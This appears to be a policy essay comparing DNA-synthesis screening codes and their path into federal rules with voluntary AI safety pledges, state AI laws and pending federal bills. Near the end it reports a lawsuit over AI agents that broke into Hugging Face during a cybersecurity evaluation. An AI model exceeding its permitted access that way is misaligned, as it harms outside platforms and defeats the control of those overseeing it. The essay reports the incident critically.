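A buyer that insists on safety precautions would be asking far more of an AI developer than of a DNA provider. Tucker estimated that pathogen sequences make up about 1 percent of the DNA synthesis market. A provider can hold those orders for review and ship the rest, and it would lose little revenue even if it refused them all. If an AI developer delays its flagship model, every customer has to wait.

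Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced such a delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the main and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, while smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 8 to 12 hours for each week of delay. The estimate excludes any improvement in the safety of Anthropic's own model, which was the purpose of the delay.

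The lead in this market can change in less than six weeks. On 28 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models. By 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second. A later start to training need not delay the release by the same amount, but a developer that waits alone risks losing customers while its rivals continue. The developers' situation is much closer to a prisoner's dilemma than DNA screening is. Trout describes an "existential race" for market share among AI developers. Anthropic's decision shows that a leading company will sometimes take that risk, but a code would need its rivals to do so too.

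### Companies outside the agreement

Most gene synthesis providers are outside the IGSC, which cannot compel them to screen. IFP, which counts roughly 200 providers worldwide, argues that screening can work without covering all of them. In its threat model, there is little benefit until more than half of providers screen and a substantial benefit at around 80 percent, provided that criminals cannot tell which ones do. Hidden tracking devices similarly cut car theft sharply in American cities, although fewer than 2 percent of cars had one. This need for secrecy is a problem for market-based codes. The IASB wanted its members to display a seal of approval to attract customers, but IFP warns that criminals can also use public lists of providers that screen to avoid them.

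AI developers cannot rely on such uncertainty. A user can find out in minutes which models refuse a request, and it is public knowledge which developers publish open-weight models. Anyone with suitable hardware can download these models' parameters, run the models and alter them, including by removing their safeguards. ChinaTalk reports that leading Chinese models are comparable to Western ones on tests of potentially dangerous biology but have much less effective safeguards, and that Chinese developers release more of their models openly.

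The nearest equivalent in gene synthesis is the benchtop synthesizer in a buyer's own laboratory. Tucker predicted in 2010 that machines able to make whole genes would reach the market within a decade and weaken the screening of commercial orders. According to ChinaTalk, these machines are limited for now by their cost and the length of DNA they can make. Manufacturers can build a check into the machine, and NSTM-6 requires new ones to refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. The rule does not apply to machines already in use, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange those machines but does not require it.

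A manufacturer can try to recover old synthesizers, but a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, because users can easily copy the files and nobody knows where all the copies are. If testers discover a dangerous ability after release, the developer can withhold the next model but cannot fix the copies already in circulation.

Few companies can afford the huge numbers of advanced chips needed to train a new frontier model. Trout estimated in 2025 that the 200,000 chips in one supercomputer used by xAI would be worth about $4 billion. US export controls also restrict what chips Chinese developers can buy. An agreement among a handful of companies could therefore cover most frontier training, even without the many smaller firms that build on their models. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading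 models. Once a developer outside the agreement releases a model with a dangerous ability, members can no longer keep that ability out of reach by holding back their own models.

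## Enforcement and the record of voluntary codes becoming law

An agreement among the leading companies needs a way to deal with members that break it, and the IGSC has never had a strong one. Its rules gained federal force only in November 2026, 17 years after the founders announced them, and only for buyers with government research money.

### What the IGSC can do to a member

The 2009 protocol has five components, none of which is a penalty. Members never have to retake the entry test, as EBRC noted, so a member could let its screening decline without the consortium noticing. *Testing Sequence Screening*, a workshop report, describes the test as a small set of controlled sequences and a second set of 1,000 mostly uncontrolled ones, and calls both "significantly out of date".

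Like other private associations, the IGSC could presumably expel a member or criticise it publicly, although the detailed history by Epstein and colleagues mentions no case of either. Expulsion would hurt a member only if its customers cared about membership. Some public buyers may care, since a 2022 California law requires the California State University system to write purchasing rules for synthetic DNA and to consider adopting the IGSC's criteria.

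One episode shows how hard it would be to establish that a member had broken the rules. In 2024, Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 companies, including 12 IGSC members, were willing to supply DNA from which a laboratory could rebuild the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers had disguised the order so that the pieces didn't exactly match any regulated pathogen. The consortium replied that its members had screened correctly and that the study was misleading, because the companies knew the orders came from people connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The customers were legitimate, but a criminal might use a legitimate customer's name. The IGSC was defending its own members, and no independent body existed to settle the dispute.

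Competition law also limits how hard members can push one another. US antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to refuse to do business with someone, even for a respectable purpose. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court ruled against dress designers who jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The guild had inspectors, hearings and fines, much as a strict industry code would, and the Court counted this private policing against it. A later case, *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), was more lenient, holding that expelling a member is automatically illegal only if the association has market power or controls something its competitors need. A consortium with most of the world's capacity could well have such power.

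According to an article in Issues in Science and Technology, antitrust worries also discourage providers from telling each other which customers they have turned away, so a buyer refused by one company can try another. The article suggests that orders for pathogen DNA bring in too little money for this information to be commercially sensitive.

A common screening standard with open membership is probably defensible under antitrust law. An agreement among AI developers to delay their models would be harder to defend because it restricts what they sell. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for a ban on competitive bidding. Developers could ask the Justice Department for its view in advance or ask Congress for an exemption, but both options depend on the government.

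### How well AI companies have kept their pledges

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, and nine more companies signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model parameters from theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that outsiders had no evidence that the company was keeping this commitment, though it may have protected its models well without saying so.

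The next round of pledges was easier to check. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. In 2025, METR counted 12 that had done so, and the other eight faced no consequences.

The newest voluntary commitments are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The companies must therefore choose their auditors before the minimum standards for internal controls, which are due by 31 January 2027. The IGSC has never required its members to hire outside auditors, so the accord will go further than the DNA code in this respect if the six companies meet their deadline.

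### From advisory board to federal rule

Congress legislated on synthetic pathogens before the industry had a code. In December 2004 it made the unauthorised synthesis of smallpox virus a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law covered any virus with more than 85 percent of the smallpox gene sequence, which arguably included the virus used in the vaccine. DNA companies feared that filling an ordinary order might make them accomplices. Epstein and colleagues report that seven companies formed an earlier consortium in 2006 partly to prevent further laws of this kind.

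In December 2006 the federal National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity urged the government to require screening and to tie research funding to the use of suppliers that screened. An interagency group that began work in June 2007 chose voluntary guidance instead. Officials worried that binding rules would slow research and put American suppliers at a disadvantage to foreign ones, and they thought the technology was changing too fast for formal regulation. Voluntary guidance also meant they did not have to create a regulator.

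The Department of Health and Human Services published its draft *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* on 27 November 2009. It recommended flagging an order only if the closest known relative of the ordered sequence was on an official list. Critics called this weaker than either industry code, because it would miss dangerous organisms not on the list, such as the SARS virus. Epstein and colleagues are less critical. The IGSC's protocol also limited extra customer checks to regulated pathogens, and the government's draft went further in describing suspicious customers.

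The final version, the Department of Health and Human Services' *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), came out that October. Officials now recommended screening all double-stranded DNA, not only orders above 200 base pairs, but declined to widen the list of dangerous sequences. They did not revise the guidance until October 2023, after a review that began in 2018, lapsed and restarted in 2020. The revised guidance was still voluntary, but it also covered RNA, single-stranded DNA and pieces as short as 50 nucleotides.

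That same month, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told agencies to make screening a condition of research funding. The White House published the resulting framework in April 2024 and revised it in September, and it was due to bind grant recipients from 26 April 2025. It relied on self-attestation, a company's own statement that it complies. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2025), a researcher could meet the requirement by looking for such a statement on the supplier's website. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's staff paper *Strengthening Gene Synthesis Security* (2024) had already discussed how a federal agency or another designated body might enforce stricter requirements.

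President Trump withdrew Biden's order in January 2025, before federal agencies had produced the tests meant to support the framework. On 5 May, nine days after the framework's start date, he ordered a replacement within 90 days. Epstein and colleagues treat the May order as rescinding the framework, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found no explicit rescission in it. Researchers were unsure which rules applied. The replacement, NSTM-6, arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

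### What NSTM-6 requires

Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must check its customers, keep records for at least eight years and run every order of 50 or more units through approved screening software. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, writes the standards, maintains the list of sequences of concern and tests the software and the suppliers, including through mock attacks. According to NTI, approved screeners must also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

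The penalties apply to funding recipients. A violation can bring immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government and lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf. An employee who learns that a laboratory has falsely certified its purchases may therefore have a financial incentive to report it, which the IGSC's protocol does not provide.

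The policy takes full effect in October 2027 if NIST can do the work. NIST's duties depend on available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford, quoted by 王, doubts that the money is certain. Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that buyers could still avoid the 50-unit minimum by joining shorter pieces.

Private buyers are the larger gap. A university laboratory with a federal grant must use a certified supplier, but a start-up funded by venture capital may buy from anyone. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25 percent of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. The share of unscreened orders could be smaller, since suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may screen everyone. Those orders could still matter more than their share suggests, because a criminal would look for suppliers that do not screen.

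Closing the gap would require a statute. S. 3741, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would require all providers that sell to US customers to screen. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* notes that the bill would also add audits and adversarial tests. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. Congress had passed neither when NTI reviewed them on 12 November. NTI hopes for a combined law early in the next Congress, which opens in January 2027, but sponsors would first have to reintroduce the bills. In California, Assemblymember Marc Berman introduced a screening bill, AB 1864, in February 2026. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader one in 2021, questioning whether a patchwork of state and federal rules suited an international problem.

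Britain's screening guidance from October 2024 is voluntary. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require every company selling synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, with fines of up to 5 percent of global annual revenue. Hopkins expects it to be adopted in 2027. New Zealand's bill would also bind private companies, but it stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. Much of the industry is outside all these rules. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have publicly identifiable screening.

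### Asilomar and the anthrax letters

Another code in biology became a condition of funding. In June 1976, 16 months after the Asilomar conference, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on the conference's precautions for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. NIH made the guidelines binding on the institutions it funded. Members of Congress introduced bills to cover private companies too, but none passed, and companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. NIH enforced the funding condition against Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, taking away some of his grants after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the required approval.

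Congress, by contrast, controlled dangerous pathogens themselves through legislation. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in autumn 2001. That October, Congress barred certain categories of people from possessing listed pathogens. By June 2002 it had also required laboratories that held them to register with the government and submit staff to security checks. These laws applied to private companies and universities alike.

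The two voluntary codes became funding conditions, while the attack led to general law within nine months. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but the difference has a plausible explanation. An agency can attach conditions to its own grants without a vote in Congress. It usually needs a statute to bind a company that takes no federal money, and legislators are more likely to pass one after people have died.

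Frontier AI developers get their money from customers and investors rather than research grants. Conditions on federal contracts could cover some of their business, but a developer could give up those contracts and still sell to everyone else. A government that wants to bind all of them needs a law that applies whether or not they have federal contracts.

### Whether the code brought the law

The IGSC arguably made regulation easier to introduce. Companies had shown that screening was practical, and officials wrote that they had developed the 2010 guidance in the context of existing industry protocols. NSTM-6 requires customer checks and eight years of records, both of which the IGSC had required since 2009. But the IGSC also followed regulators, revising its protocol in 2024 partly to match new federal rules.

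Providers have also asked for regulation. Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks endorsed screening bills, and according to NTI, major American synthesis companies support a law covering the whole US market. Their motives may be partly commercial, since a company that already screens would gain from a law that made its cheaper rivals pay for screening too.

A less flattering reading is that the code delayed the law by making the problem look solved, but the evidence for it is limited. The advisory board had asked for required screening in 2006, and a 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organisation, found voluntary compliance "pervasive". This could explain why officials did so little for the rest of that decade. However, the government had settled on voluntary guidance before the IGSC existed, citing foreign competition and changing technology. The Venter Institute's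 report also argued that a funding condition would give companies a strong incentive to comply, so it did not make a case for inaction. When Newsom vetoed the 2021 bill, he objected to a patchwork of rules and did not claim that the IGSC had made them unnecessary.

The timing better fits a third explanation, that federal action was mainly a response to new threats. Hopkins counts three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 in the four years from 2022, a rise from one every four years to more than four a year. The count includes letters, reports and failed bills, so it measures attention more than law. But the first federal order to make screening a condition of funding was about AI, and Hopkins also points to the pandemic and to intelligence reports of foreign weapons programmes.

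AI developers have also joined the campaign. An open letter of 3 June 2026 called for mandatory DNA screening and record keeping. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) also lists life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials. A year before the letter, Trump had ordered the process that led to NSTM-6, so the letter cannot have started it. The three AI executives were asking for rules whose direct costs would fall on another industry, though all three later supported calls to slow AI development too.

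The most plausible account, which combines the first and third readings, is that fear of AI and pandemics determined when the government acted, and the industry's practice shaped what the government required. The chronology cannot prove this, because nobody can observe the same industry without the IGSC. The companies also wrote their code while expecting regulation, so the influence may have run as much from the expected law to the code as the other way.

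### AI's faster path to binding rules

The gap between voluntary pledges and laws was much shorter for AI than for gene synthesis. The timelines below start with the IGSC's announcement in November 2009 and the first White House AI pledges in July 2023.

| Rule | Date | Time since first pledges |
|---|---|---|
| California's DNA purchasing law for state universities | Signed August 2022 | 12 years 9 months |
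| NSTM-6 | Issued November 2026, in full force October 2027 | 17 years, or nearly 18 |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Applied from August 2025 | 2 years |
| California's SB 53 | In force January 2026 | 2 years 5 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due in force January 2027 | 3 years 5 months |

The European Commission proposed the EU's law in April 2021, before the companies made their pledges, so the pledges did not prompt it. They had more influence on the content of SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. That law made a practice the companies had begun voluntarily into a legal duty. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. New York's law also requires safety plans and incident reports. All three laws bind companies whether or not they take public money, so AI regulation has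 already departed from the pattern of Asilomar and DNA screening.

The maximum fines vary widely. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter, when its revenue was $17 billion. The European Commission, whose enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026, can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $2 billion for a company earning revenue at that rate.

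No comparable federal statute exists yet. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals before Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

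Courts may act sooner. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleged that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. Eight other states had sued OpenAI in October, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not.

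Gene synthesis companies have faced few negligence suits, but a 2010 article in Issues in Science and Technology discussed how a voluntary standard might affect one. A provider that followed government-approved guidelines could argue that it had taken reasonable care, while one that ignored them would be easier to blame. The same reasoning could apply to AI pledges. If a developer promised to secure its models and failed to do so, a plaintiff may quote the promise in court, even though nobody could have enforced it when the company signed it.
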